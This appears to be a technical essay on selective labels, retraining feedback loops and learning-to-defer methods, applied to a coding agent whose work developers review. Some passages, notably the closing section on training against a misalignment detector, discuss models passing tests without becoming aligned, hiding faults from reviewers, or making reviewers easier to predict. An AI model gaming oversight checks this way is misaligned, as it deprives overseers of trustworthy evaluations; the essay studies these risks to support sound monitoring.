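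Missing data do less damage when the recorded facts explain why they are missing, because an analyst can then fill the gap from similar cases. But reviewers often act on things that nobody records. If two defendants have identical files, a judge may release the one whose brother promises in court to drive them to the hearing. Released defendants will then do better than detained ones with the same file would have done, and collecting more records of released defendants will not correct an estimate based on them. Similarly, a developer may review a code change because they remember that a colleague wrote that module in a hurry. The log contains the change and the verdict but not the reason for the review, so the reviewed changes may be worse than unreviewed ones that look the same on paper.

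### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs and flags 1,000 of them for review. The error rate is 10% among the flagged outputs and 5% among the rest. The developer reads only the flagged outputs but recognises every error in them. Training on the developer's corrections removes 80 of the 100 errors in the flagged outputs and leaves the other outputs as they were.

| | Before training | After training |
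|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 1,000 flagged outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Errors among the 9,000 others | 450 | 450 |
| Error rate seen in review | 10% | 2% |
| True error rate | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Share of all errors that lie outside review | 82% | 96% |

The error rate in review has fallen by four fifths and the true rate by about a seventh. The agent makes 80 fewer errors, which the developer no longer has to fix. But the error rate in review used to be higher than the true rate and is now less than half of it. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the developer read everything but missed some faults. Here the developer recognises every fault in the cases reviewed, and the estimate is wrong only because those cases were not independently selected.

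A careful team might have measured the true error rate once, before training, and found it to be 55% of the rate seen in review. Using that ratio after training gives an estimate of 1.1%. The estimate would be right if training had also removed 80% of the errors in the unflagged outputs, which is possible because the same habits may cause errors in both flagged and unflagged outputs. The review log would look the same whether or not training had removed those unflagged errors.

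### How selection can feed on itself

The agent in this example flags the same kinds of output before and after training. But if a product uses past corrections to decide where reviewers should look next, the selection can get steadily worse. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem for software that sends police to places where officers have previously found crime.

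The model is of a town with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each recorded incident, colored by district. Each morning someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the district matching its color. The officer discovers a crime there with probability λ_A or λ_B, and each discovery adds another ball of that color. Ideally, the officer's time would end up divided in proportion to the districts' crime rates.

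Let *x* be the share of balls that belong to A. On days when the urn gains a ball, the chance that it is an A ball is

*x*λ_A / (*x*λ_A + (1 − *x*)λ_B).

If A has the higher crime rate, this is greater than *x* whenever both colors are present, so A's share tends to grow from any starting point. Ensign and colleagues make the argument exact with a theorem by the mathematician Henrik Renlund, which implies that the share settles where (λ_A − λ_B) · *x*(1 − *x*) equals zero and is falling as *x* increases. When A's rate is higher, the only such point is *x* = 1. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer should spend about 52% of the time in the district with the 11% rate, but eventually goes only there.

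If the two rates are equal, the expression is zero for every *x*. The share then settles at a random level, so the officer never discovers that the districts are the same. The distribution of that level depends only on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start.

Reports from residents help because they arrive regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, where the busier district should receive 56.7% of the patrols. When the urn used only the officers' discoveries, every patrol went to that district. If residents' reports carry equal weight, the formula gives it about 60%. For a coding agent, the counterpart would be bug reports from users of the finished software, which can arrive whether or not a developer reviewed the change.

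Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct the process. Whenever the officer discovers a crime, their method draws a second ball from the urn and adds a ball for the crime's district only if the second ball has the other district's color. The chance of adding an A ball becomes *x* · λ_A · (1 − *x*), and that of adding a B ball becomes (1 − *x*) · λ_B · *x*. The ratio of these chances is λ_A to λ_B, whatever the value of *x*. So if patrols go to A 90% of the time, the software discards 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. In simulations the corrected urn approached the true proportions, and the same filter improved a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changes to its internal workings. But both formulas contain *x*(1 − *x*), so the urn changes very slowly once one district gets almost all the patrols. The correction also relies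 on officers and residents recording crime at its true rate in each district, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

The crime rates in the model are fixed, whereas training on corrections lowers the error rate in the kind of work reviewers check. By the same formula, the drift reverses once that rate falls below the rate elsewhere. But when nearly all reviews go to one kind of work, *x*(1 − *x*) is close to zero and the reversal is slow, so reviewers could spend a long time on work that training has already improved.

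### Whether repeated retraining settles down

The urn changes where people look. A model can also change the outcomes themselves, as when a bank charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that influence the data on which their successors train. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Retraining replaces each model with the one that best fits the data its predecessor produced:

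θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ_t),

where ℓ measures the error. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a smaller error on the data that its own use would produce.

Their example is a biased coin. A visible feature *X* is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*X*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*, so the prediction changes the coin's bias. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model trained before anyone uses it learns θ = 0.2. Using the model then changes the coin's bias, and successive rounds of retraining give θ = 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching a stable value of 0.25. At that value, when *X* is +1, the model gives heads a 75% probability, and heads comes up 75% of the time.

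The optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error, has θ = ⅓. It predicts 83% for an event that happens 77% of the time, yet its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. This is because its bolder predictions bias the coin further, which makes the outcome easier to predict. An agent that pursued this kind of optimum against its reviewers' verdicts would gain by making the reviewers easier to predict, which would weaken their independent judgement. Ordinary retraining does not optimize for this effect, because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

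Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the error around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the error changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Retraining can fail to converge if the data respond too strongly, the error curves too little or its slope changes too abruptly. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

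Convergence is weak evidence of a model's quality. Stable and optimal models are close when the data respond only weakly to the model, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available. The data are *z* = εθ and the error is −βθ*z* + (γ/2)θ². With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.7, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.7, so the model approaches zero. But the error after deployment is −0.2θ², which is highest at zero. The condition for convergence holds throughout, so someone who checked only whether successive versions had stopped changing would conclude that retraining had succeeded.

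Recent work is more encouraging about strong feedback. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if only a fraction 1 − α of the data responds to the model, retraining tolerates a correspondingly larger ε. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, starts from the assumption that outcomes also depend on something the model doesn't influence. The time people spend watching a video, for example, depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which follows from the platform's own prediction. Write the average outcome as α*f** + *bf*_t, where *f** is the stable signal, *f*_t the current model and *b* the strength of the feedback. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

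*f*_{t+1} = (α*f** + *bf*_t)/(1 + δ).

If *b* = 3 and there is no penalty, every round triples the influence of the previous model and the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 6, that influence is multiplied by 3/7 each round, and the model settles at (α/4)*f**. Its predictions are on the wrong scale, but they rank the videos by quality. Hardt also shows that, if the feedback stays constant, two rounds of retraining are enough to work out *b*.

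In code review, the stable signal would be the part of the developers' verdicts that the agent's own outputs have not shaped. That signal doesn't include faults that no developer notices, so retraining can recover the signal perfectly and still leave the permission check out. Hardt's analysis also covers only deployment that changes how often each kind of case appears in the data, not deployment that removes a kind entirely. If the feedback is stronger for some kinds of output than for others, the model no longer settles on a uniformly scaled copy of *f**, so even the ranking can be wrong.

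### Clinical models retrained on their own effects

Hospitals offer a close parallel, because doctors act on a model's warnings and the results enter the records that later models learn from. A 2023 study by Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this process with 130,000 intensive care admissions at two institutions, in New York and Boston. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, if a warning leads to treatment that saves the patient, the record shows alarming signs followed by survival. A model that trains on many such records learns to underestimate the danger of those signs.

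ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after one round of retraining. A new mortality model trained on records made after the hospital began using a kidney injury model lost 8% to 15%. Two models used at the same time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The data came from real patients, but the doctors' responses were simulated, so the size of the losses depends on the researchers' assumptions about how doctors would act.

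A software team could have the same problem. If developers double-check every database change because a model rates such changes as risky, few database faults will reach users. A later model trained on the faults users report will rate database changes as safe.

The opposite loop confirms a model's predictions. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical rule that denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%. The model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They are denied the treatment and die, so the retrained model puts the chance at zero. Measuring the model's accuracy will not expose this problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) characterises the models that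 harm patients once in use but still separate high-risk from low-risk patients as well as before. It also finds that a decline in that separation can be a sign that the model is helping.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that a feedback loop could show up in the rate of false alarms but not in the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients. Models updated continually on new data were more vulnerable to such loops than models refitted on all the data.

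Retraining is not harmful in itself. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), a model used emergency triage data to predict which patients a hospital would admit. Over the simulated years 2018 to 2023, the original model was right 83.0% of the time, and a version retrained every six months was right 85.9% of the time. Retraining every three months did no better. The simulation was based on past admissions, which the model had presumably not influenced, so retraining could track real changes, such as those during the pandemic, without also picking up the model's own effects.

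Separating the two requires a record of where the model intervened. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking which patients a prediction has affected, and *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that leaving out outcomes the model may have altered could reduce the contamination. Another option is to withhold the model's output for some patients at random. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) notes that this gives accurate estimates but may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the tool. This would be easier for a software company, which can review a few unflagged changes at random without withholding the model's output from anyone.

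### Weighting the reviewed cases

If a company knows how likely each output was to be reviewed, it can correct for the selection by giving each reviewed case a weight of

1/*P*(*D* = 1 | *X*).

A reviewed output that had a one in four chance of being selected counts as four, because on average it represents itself and three similar outputs that nobody reviewed. The filter that Ensign and colleagues apply to the urn uses a version of this idea, but it discards records instead of weighting them.

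In the example of 10,000 outputs, the method fails because the developer never opens an unflagged output. Those outputs have zero probability of review, so no weighting can make the flagged outputs represent them. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that zero probabilities are common under selective labels. For example, some defendants in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release because of the charge, so the records contain no released defendants like them, and a model's predictions for them are extrapolated from other people.

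Very small review probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If developers opened one unflagged output in a hundred, each opened output would count as a hundred, and a single extra error among them would raise the estimated total by 100. The weights depend only on recorded facts. If developers opened those few outputs because they looked odd, and did not record that, the sample would contain too many errors and weighting would multiply the excess.

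When a kind of case is almost never reviewed, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose substituting the experts' consistency for the missing answer. If nearly every expert would dismiss that kind of case, they label it harmless in the training data. They tested this on records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 47,305 children, and the tests used only each child's first referral. On the real data, the method made almost no difference to measured performance, because workers would confidently dismiss few of the cases. In a partly artificial version with many such cases, a model trained only on investigated reports did much worse, and the weakness showed only when the test data included the dismissed cases.

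The proposal assumes that experts who agree are right. That may hold for experienced call workers, but using the method on a coding agent would turn the reviewers' blind spots into training data. If no developer opens routine-looking changes, the method would label those changes correct, including any that lack a permission check. De-Arteaga and colleagues list experts' shared misconceptions as a problem for later work.

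### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

When reviewers differ in leniency, the lenient ones' cases can provide some of the outcomes that would be unobserved under a stricter reviewer. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 70%, a model can be compared with the stricter judge using a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. The method starts with the defendants whom the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The model selects the riskiest of them for detention until 70% of the lenient judge's original caseload remains free, and the failures in that group are then compared with those among the defendants the strict judge released. This doesn't require guessing what anyone the lenient judge detained would have done, but it cannot evaluate a model that would release more than 90%.

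Judges may differ in skill as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) works through an example with 600 negligent and 400 careful defendants in civil cases. One judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the careful liable, or 59% of all defendants. Another finds 330 of the negligent and 180 of the careful liable, or 51%. The judge who finds liability more often is harder on the negligent but easier on the careful, so a single scale from lenient to strict misdescribes both judges. A developer who rejects more changes than a colleague may be stricter, or may just be better at spotting faults.

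A randomised trial can establish more. D'Amour discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly assigns cases to people working with or without AI advice. If the outcome depends on the decision and not on who or what made it, the trial can measure the exact difference in loss from errors between the two arrangements, even though many outcomes remain hidden.

When outcomes are known only for the changes that reviewers accept, the data can only bound how well an AI system would perform if it decided alone. Suppose that 8% of all changes are ones that reviewers reject but an automatic approver would accept, and that wrongly accepting a change does as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. The automatic approver would be 8 percentage points worse than the reviewers if all of those changes were faulty and 8 points better if all were sound, so the range is 16 points wide. Combining a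 strict group of reviewers with a lenient one narrows the range further than contraction does, because each group reveals outcomes that the other leaves hidden.

### Bounds when unrecorded knowledge matters

If reviewers act on facts that nobody recorded, the developer can often give only a range for the error rate. In the example of 10,000 outputs after training, the developer found 20 errors in the 1,000 reviewed outputs. Without assumptions about the other 9,000, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 90.2%.

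Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow such ranges by limiting how far the unexamined cases may differ from examined ones that look the same on paper. The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit for

*P*(*Y** = 1 | *D* = 0, *X*) − *P*(*Y** = 1 | *D* = 1, *X*),

where *Y** is the true outcome, whether or not anyone observed it. The limits can come from a related outcome that is available for everyone, or from the random assignment of cases to reviewers. The method then gives the highest and lowest values of the model's accuracy that fit the data. It still requires every kind of case to have some chance of examination.

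Rambachan and colleagues applied this to loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded factors suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated a "breakdown" level, the amount of hidden difference at which that gap would disappear, and readers can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

The same arithmetic applies to the agent. If the error rate among unread outputs is between 0 and 5 percentage points higher than the 2% seen in review, the overall rate is between 2% and 6.5%. The claim that the overall rate is below 5% is false if the difference exceeds about 3.3 points. In the example the true difference is 3 points, so the overall rate is 4.7% and the claim is narrowly correct.

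Training makes the limits hard to choose. Before training, the unflagged outputs had an error rate 5 points lower than the flagged ones, as expected if the agent flags its riskier work. A team could reasonably have assumed that unflagged outputs are never worse than flagged ones. Training on the corrections left the unflagged outputs with the higher error rate, but the review log doesn't show this change. The team's assumption would then put the overall error rate at 2% or less, when the true rate is 4.7%.

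Some firm conclusions are possible even when the answer is a range. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy for each of two groups of people and its fairness between them. The frontier consists of the best achievable trade-offs. Without assumptions about how people selected the cases, the data determine only a set of possible frontiers. But under one common measure of accuracy and fairness, the data sometimes show that the current algorithm is not on any possible frontier. Liu and colleagues can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be.

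Locating the frontier exactly requires two assumptions. First, cases with known outcomes must be no different from other cases with the same recorded facts. Second, every kind of case must have a real chance of having a known outcome. A developer who chooses which changes to review on a hunch violates the first assumption, and one who reviews only the changes the agent flags violates the second.

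## Theory: learning when to ask a person

In the example of 10,000 outputs, the agent used a fixed rule to flag work for review. A company can instead train the agent to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Researchers call this learning to defer.

An older approach, rejection learning, lets a model decline to answer in exchange for a fixed penalty, so it declines whenever its confidence is too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores how accurate the person answering instead would be. For example, a model that looks for melanoma may be unreliable on a type without pigment. It should pass those cases to a doctor if the doctor recognises them more often than it does, but answer them itself if the doctor is worse, even when its confidence is low.

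Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore score the model and the person as one system. For a case with recorded facts *x* and right answer *y*, let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer and *m* the person's, and let *r*(*x*) = 1 if the system defers. The joint loss is

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1}],

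where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the share of cases that the combined system gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best system defers when

max over *y* of *P*(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ *P*(*Y* = *M* | *x*),

that is, when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. The person may know things that *x* leaves out, but the system only has to learn how often the person is right about cases that look like this one. If asking has a cost *c*, the system subtracts *c* from the right-hand side.

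Training the model and the deferral rule together also lets the model concentrate on cases the person handles poorly. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the person classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model is too simple to handle both. If the model is trained alone, it compromises and does badly on each group, but with joint training it leaves the larger group to the person and learns the smaller one well. A coding agent trained jointly would improve most where its reviewers are weak, so its remaining faults would tend to be ones reviewers can catch. This requires training data that contain the right answers as well as the reviewers' verdicts.

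### When the verdict also counts as the truth

Most products record only the verdict. Suppose a company stores it as the right answer. The effect can be derived from the formulas by setting *Y* = *M*. The reviewer is then right by definition, *P*(*Y* = *M* | *x*) is always 1, and the system defers when

max over *y* of *P*(*M* = *y* | *x*) ≤ 1 − *c*.

If there is no penalty for asking, the system defers every case. If the penalty for asking is a tenth of the penalty for an error, it defers whenever it cannot predict the reviewer's verdict with more than 90% confidence. Neither rule depends on the reviewer's skill, which agrees with a theorem by Madras and colleagues that learning to defer reduces to rejection learning when the person's loss is the same in every case.

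A system that follows this rule asks about changes where the reviewer is hard to predict, which are not necessarily the ones the agent or the reviewer gets wrong. The table compares it with a system trained on the truth, for three invented kinds of code change and a cost of 0.1. Each system can accept a change, reject it or ask the developer, and neither can tell changes of the same kind apart.

| Kind of change | Sound | Developer accepts | Developer is right | System trained on the truth | System trained on verdicts |
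|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 50% | 50% | 100% | Asks | Asks |
| Renamed variables | 100% | 50% | 50% | Accepts | Asks |
| Customer-data queries | 40% | 100% | 40% | Rejects | Accepts |

The developer knows the database well, so both systems ask about it. The renamed variables all work, but the developer rejects half of them over taste, so the system trained on verdicts keeps asking about them. Most of the customer-data queries lack a permission check, and this developer never notices that it is missing. The system trained on verdicts predicts with certainty that the developer will approve the queries, so it accepts them without asking.

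Judged by the true loss, a system trained on verdicts asks this developer at least as often as it should. If it can predict the verdict with more than 90% confidence, it can copy the developer and be right almost as often as the developer is, so asking would not be worthwhile. But the system wastes the developer's time on matters of taste, and when it doesn't ask, it repeats the developer's likely mistakes. It also records no errors among the customer-data queries, so the company has no reason to send them to a security specialist.

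Training the agent on the same verdicts makes those verdicts easier to predict. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the approval rate rose from 84% to 99%, whether training had repaired the visible faults or replaced them with hidden ones. A system that could not tell the changes apart would ask about all of them before training and none afterwards. Ending the review would let through only ten more bad changes per 1,000, because the developer was already missing the rest. But the rule would end review both for the agent with 5% bad changes and for the one with 20%.

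### Learning only from the cases passed on

The theory so far assumes a collection of past cases with known answers. A product that starts without these cases has to learn while it works, and it may get a label only when it asks a person. In that case, it creates its own selective labels. If it is too cautious about some kind of case, the extra reviews will correct it, but if it is too confident, it stops asking and gets no labels that could correct it.

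*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) describes a very cautious method that starts with no answered questions. It represents each question as a point in space, with similar questions close together. For each possible answer, it finds the smallest convex shape that contains all the questions to which an expert has given that answer. It answers a new question itself only if the point falls inside one of these shapes, and otherwise asks the expert. If the questions that share an answer form a convex region, the method never makes a mistake. But the bound on how many times it asks the expert grows like (log *T*)^*d*, where *T* is the number of questions and *d* the number of dimensions, and language models represent text in hundreds of dimensions. The paper therefore also offers a version that guesses more freely.

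In most products, people cannot review everything the system is unsure about. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers. In the paper's model, each reviewer's decision settles what happens to a post and also becomes training data.

In the model, the software can identify each post's type, such as text or video, but only a human reviewer can determine its harmfulness. Harmfulness is positive for posts that should come down and negative for posts that should stay up. The software keeps or removes each post at once, decides whether to queue it for review, and chooses which queued post the reviewers see next. The reviewer reverses the software's decision if it was wrong.

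Suppose first that the software knows how harmfulness varies within each type. It can then calculate *r*, the expected harm per period of leaving a post of that type unreviewed, after making the better of the two automatic choices. If ℓ is the number of periods for which people view such posts, the software queues a post when

β · *r* · ℓ ≥ the number of posts of that type already waiting,

where β sets the balance between mistakes and delay. Posts about which the software would have to toss a coin have a large *r*. Posts of a type that is almost always harmful have a small one, because the software can simply remove them.

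### Why optimism collects too few labels

The software usually has to estimate *r* from past reviews. The standard way to handle uncertainty in this branch of mathematics is optimism, which here means using the highest value of *r* consistent with the data. A type with few reviews gets a high estimate, so the software sends more of it to reviewers, which makes the estimate more accurate.

Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which this fails. Text posts are harmful half the time and videos 95% of the time, but people view a video for only 1/96 as long. By the time videos start to arrive, many text posts are waiting, and the reviewers work on the type with the longer queue. Even on the most optimistic estimate, reviewing one video prevents less harm than reviewing one text post. Lykouris and Weng prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2/*T* over *T* periods, the reviewers never see a video.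 The software then has no data on videos, so it estimates their average harmfulness as zero and leaves them all up.

Someone who knew the facts would also have skipped the review, but would have removed the videos. The optimistic rule counts how a review affects the post under review, but not how the resulting label would affect every later post of the same type.

Their solution is a second queue for posts whose review would help the software learn. A post enters this queue if the data are consistent with its type being, on average, either harmful or harmless by more than a set margin. The queue holds one post at a time, and reviewers take that post before any other. The number of posts that pass through it grows only with the logarithm of *T*, so learning takes up a shrinking share of the reviewers' time. Lykouris and Weng prefer this to assigning some reviewers permanently to labelling,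 because the numbers of posts and available reviewers fluctuate.

For a coding agent, such a queue would send a developer a few changes of a neglected type even when other changes looked more urgent. The software chooses the cases and stops once it has a confident estimate of a type's average, so this would not be a random audit. If 95% of database queries are sound, the second queue will soon stop taking them, and the software will have to rely on the ordinary queue to find the faulty 5%.

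### Premature confidence

A system can also stop asking too early because its first few reviews happened to go well. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study this problem for a language model whose difficult questions go to a queue of experts. The model gives each answer a confidence level, for example by answering the question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appears. Nobody knows in advance how accurate the answers at each level are. The system learns this only from the questions it defers, after an expert has reached them.

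If the accuracy at each level were known, the system would defer whenever the accuracy was below a threshold. The threshold falls as the queue grows, because each added question delays those behind it. An obvious way to estimate the accuracy at a level is to take the share of answers reviewed so far at that level that were correct.

Suppose the system's true accuracy is 0.7 and it should defer to a person when accuracy is below 0.9. It starts with five reviews, then defers only while the average accuracy of its reviewed answers is below 0.9. The first five answers are all correct with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The average is then 1, so the system stops asking permanently, because without new reviews the average can't change. In another 6% of cases, four of the first five answers and all of the next five are correct, which brings the average to exactly 0.9, and the system again stops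 asking permanently. Without the five initial reviews, this would happen whenever the first reviewed answer was correct, which is 70% of the time.

The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, KL-PBD (for Kullback–Leibler and "pessimistic Bellman deferral"), replaces the average with the lowest accuracy that is still plausible. After *n* reviews with average *p*, it uses the smallest *q* for which

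*n* · kl(*p*, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*,

where *T* is the total number of rounds and kl(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) measures how poorly an accuracy of *q* would explain an average of *p*. A level with no reviews starts at zero. Lykouris and Weng's software is optimistic about the value of a review, and KL-PBD is pessimistic about the model, so in both cases uncertainty favors asking.

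If every review so far has found a correct answer, *p* is 1 and the condition simplifies to *n* · log(1/*q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*. For *T* = 10,000 the right-hand side is 11.43, and log(1/0.9) is 0.105. With the threshold held at 0.9, 109 reviews in a row must therefore find a correct answer before the system stops asking. At a true accuracy of 0.7, the chance of such a run is less than one in 10¹⁶. The drawback is that even a flawless model must pass 109 reviews at each confidence level, and a single error raises the number to 145. But the requirement grows slowly with the number of questions, and is 133 for ten times as many.

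Saketos and colleagues measure performance by regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the accuracies from the start. If the accuracies of all *K* confidence levels differ from the thresholds by at least γ, the regret of KL-PBD grows at most in proportion to *K* log(*T*)/γ. Without that separation, it grows roughly like √(*KT*), so the average regret per question still shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

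They tested the method on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA), using small models from the Qwen family. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for asking an expert, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The table gives the average regret after 100,000 questions for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

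| Rule | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence taken at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD with a less cautious bound | 35 | 108 | 40 |

On the medical questions, the model's confidence barely predicted its accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time, so a system that trusted the confidence did badly. On NuminaMath, confidence predicted accuracy well enough that trusting it beat the standard version of KL-PBD. The less cautious version had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and data.

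The plain average also produced uneven results. With one of the smaller models on NuminaMath, repeated runs of the same system deferred between 15% and 31% of questions, and their regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. The runs that deferred least had the highest regret. Their operators would have seen few requests for review and no sign of trouble, because the system never learns whether an answer it accepted was wrong.

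These guarantees apply only to a model that stays the same. When a company retrains its agent on corrections, the agent's accuracies can change, so 109 good reviews of the old version do not show that the new one is above the threshold.

### The assumption that experts are always right

Lykouris and Weng, Réveillard and colleagues, and Saketos and colleagues all assume that the person reviewing a case finds the right answer. Content moderators in the model see a post's exact harmfulness, and the experts in the queue always answer correctly. Real reviewers miss faults, and these methods don't protect against that.

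If a confidence level again has a true accuracy of 0.7, but the reviewer approves every correct answer and nine in ten of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 97%. If KL-PBD treats approvals as correct answers, it will classify the level as above 0.9 after roughly 313 reviews and stop asking. More reviews would only strengthen that result. Pessimism guards against drawing conclusions from too few labels, but the problem here is that many of the labels are wrong. In the method of Réveillard and colleagues, one wrong label can extend the shape for one answer to cover questions that have a different answer. The system will then answer those questions wrongly without asking about them.

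Several papers drop the assumption, usually by getting the truth from another source. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows experts to make mistakes, come and go, and become more or less reliable over time, as a tired clinician might. After each case, the system learns only whether the model or expert it chose was right. Under some technical conditions, that is enough for its average regret to shrink towards zero. But this feedback has to come from outside, and Dang and colleagues point out that one can judge an expert's reliability only against a consistent source of truth.

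With such a source, even a poor expert can be useful. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Their system learns to correct the expert's answer while also learning whether the answer is worth buying. If *h* is the system's own prediction and *M* the expert's, the final prediction is

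*M* + Δ(*M* − *h*),

where Δ is a correction that the system must fix before it sees *M*. While the correction is still poor, the expert looks worse than they are. A system that reacted by no longer asking would never improve the correction, so Montreuil and colleagues make an allowance for the errors that come from learning. On four sets of test data, their method had lower total costs than seven alternatives that used experts' answers unchanged.

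A similar system could learn that a certain developer is too lenient with customer-data queries and give those approvals less weight. But it would have to find out the true outcome of every case, including those where it asked nobody. Montreuil and colleagues also assume that asking does not change what is being predicted. That assumption does not hold here, because a developer's verdict decides whether a change enters the project, and training on the verdict affects what the agent writes next.

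*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) is the closest match to training on corrections, because the system it studies has no source of correct labels other than the people it consults. In its example, a company asks a few employees to label job applications, trains a classifier on those labels, and sends uncertain applications back to the same employees. Suppose three quarters of the employees are biased against one group of applicants and the rest against another. Each employee is always right about the group they judge fairly and right half the time about the other. If the system picks employees at random, its decisions are 62.5% accurate for the group most employees are biased against and 87.5% accurate for the other.

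Keswani and colleagues prove that further training on the employees' pooled labels does not narrow this gap. The training gives more weight to people who agree with the pooled answer, and for the second group that answer reflects the majority's bias.

Their remedy is to give the system some initial knowledge of who is good at what, such as which moderators write in the dialect of a post. In one simulation, each of two experts was reliable on one kind of case and right only 20% of the time on the other. A weak initial preference for the right expert, 0.6 against 0.4, brought accuracy to 92%, compared with 60% with no initial preference. The gain was much smaller in a test with real Twitter posts and 40 simulated moderators. When the system started with two suitable moderators for each dialect, accuracy was 82%, against 79% for moderators picked at random.

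A software company could use the same idea to send changes that involve permissions to a security engineer. The method can also find good reviewers whom the initial preferences overlooked, but the proof requires that accurate reviewers already hold more than half the total weight for that kind of case. If nobody on a team checks permissions, the team cannot meet that condition for the orders function.

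## The argument over training on a check or holding it back

Suppose the team finds a security engineer who does notice missing permission checks. The company could train the agent on the engineer's verdicts so that it learns to write the checks, or it could keep the verdicts out of training and use them only to measure how good the agent is. AI safety researchers disagree about the same choice for alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

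### Two ways to use a test

Matt MacDermott makes the case for holding a test back in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and one in ten produces an aligned model. 90% of aligned models pass a test, and 90% of misaligned ones fail it. A small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails is enough to make it pass without making it aligned.

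The developer could pick an idea at random, train a model and run the test only at the end. If the model failed, the developer would discard it and try another idea. Of every 1,000 models trained this way, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

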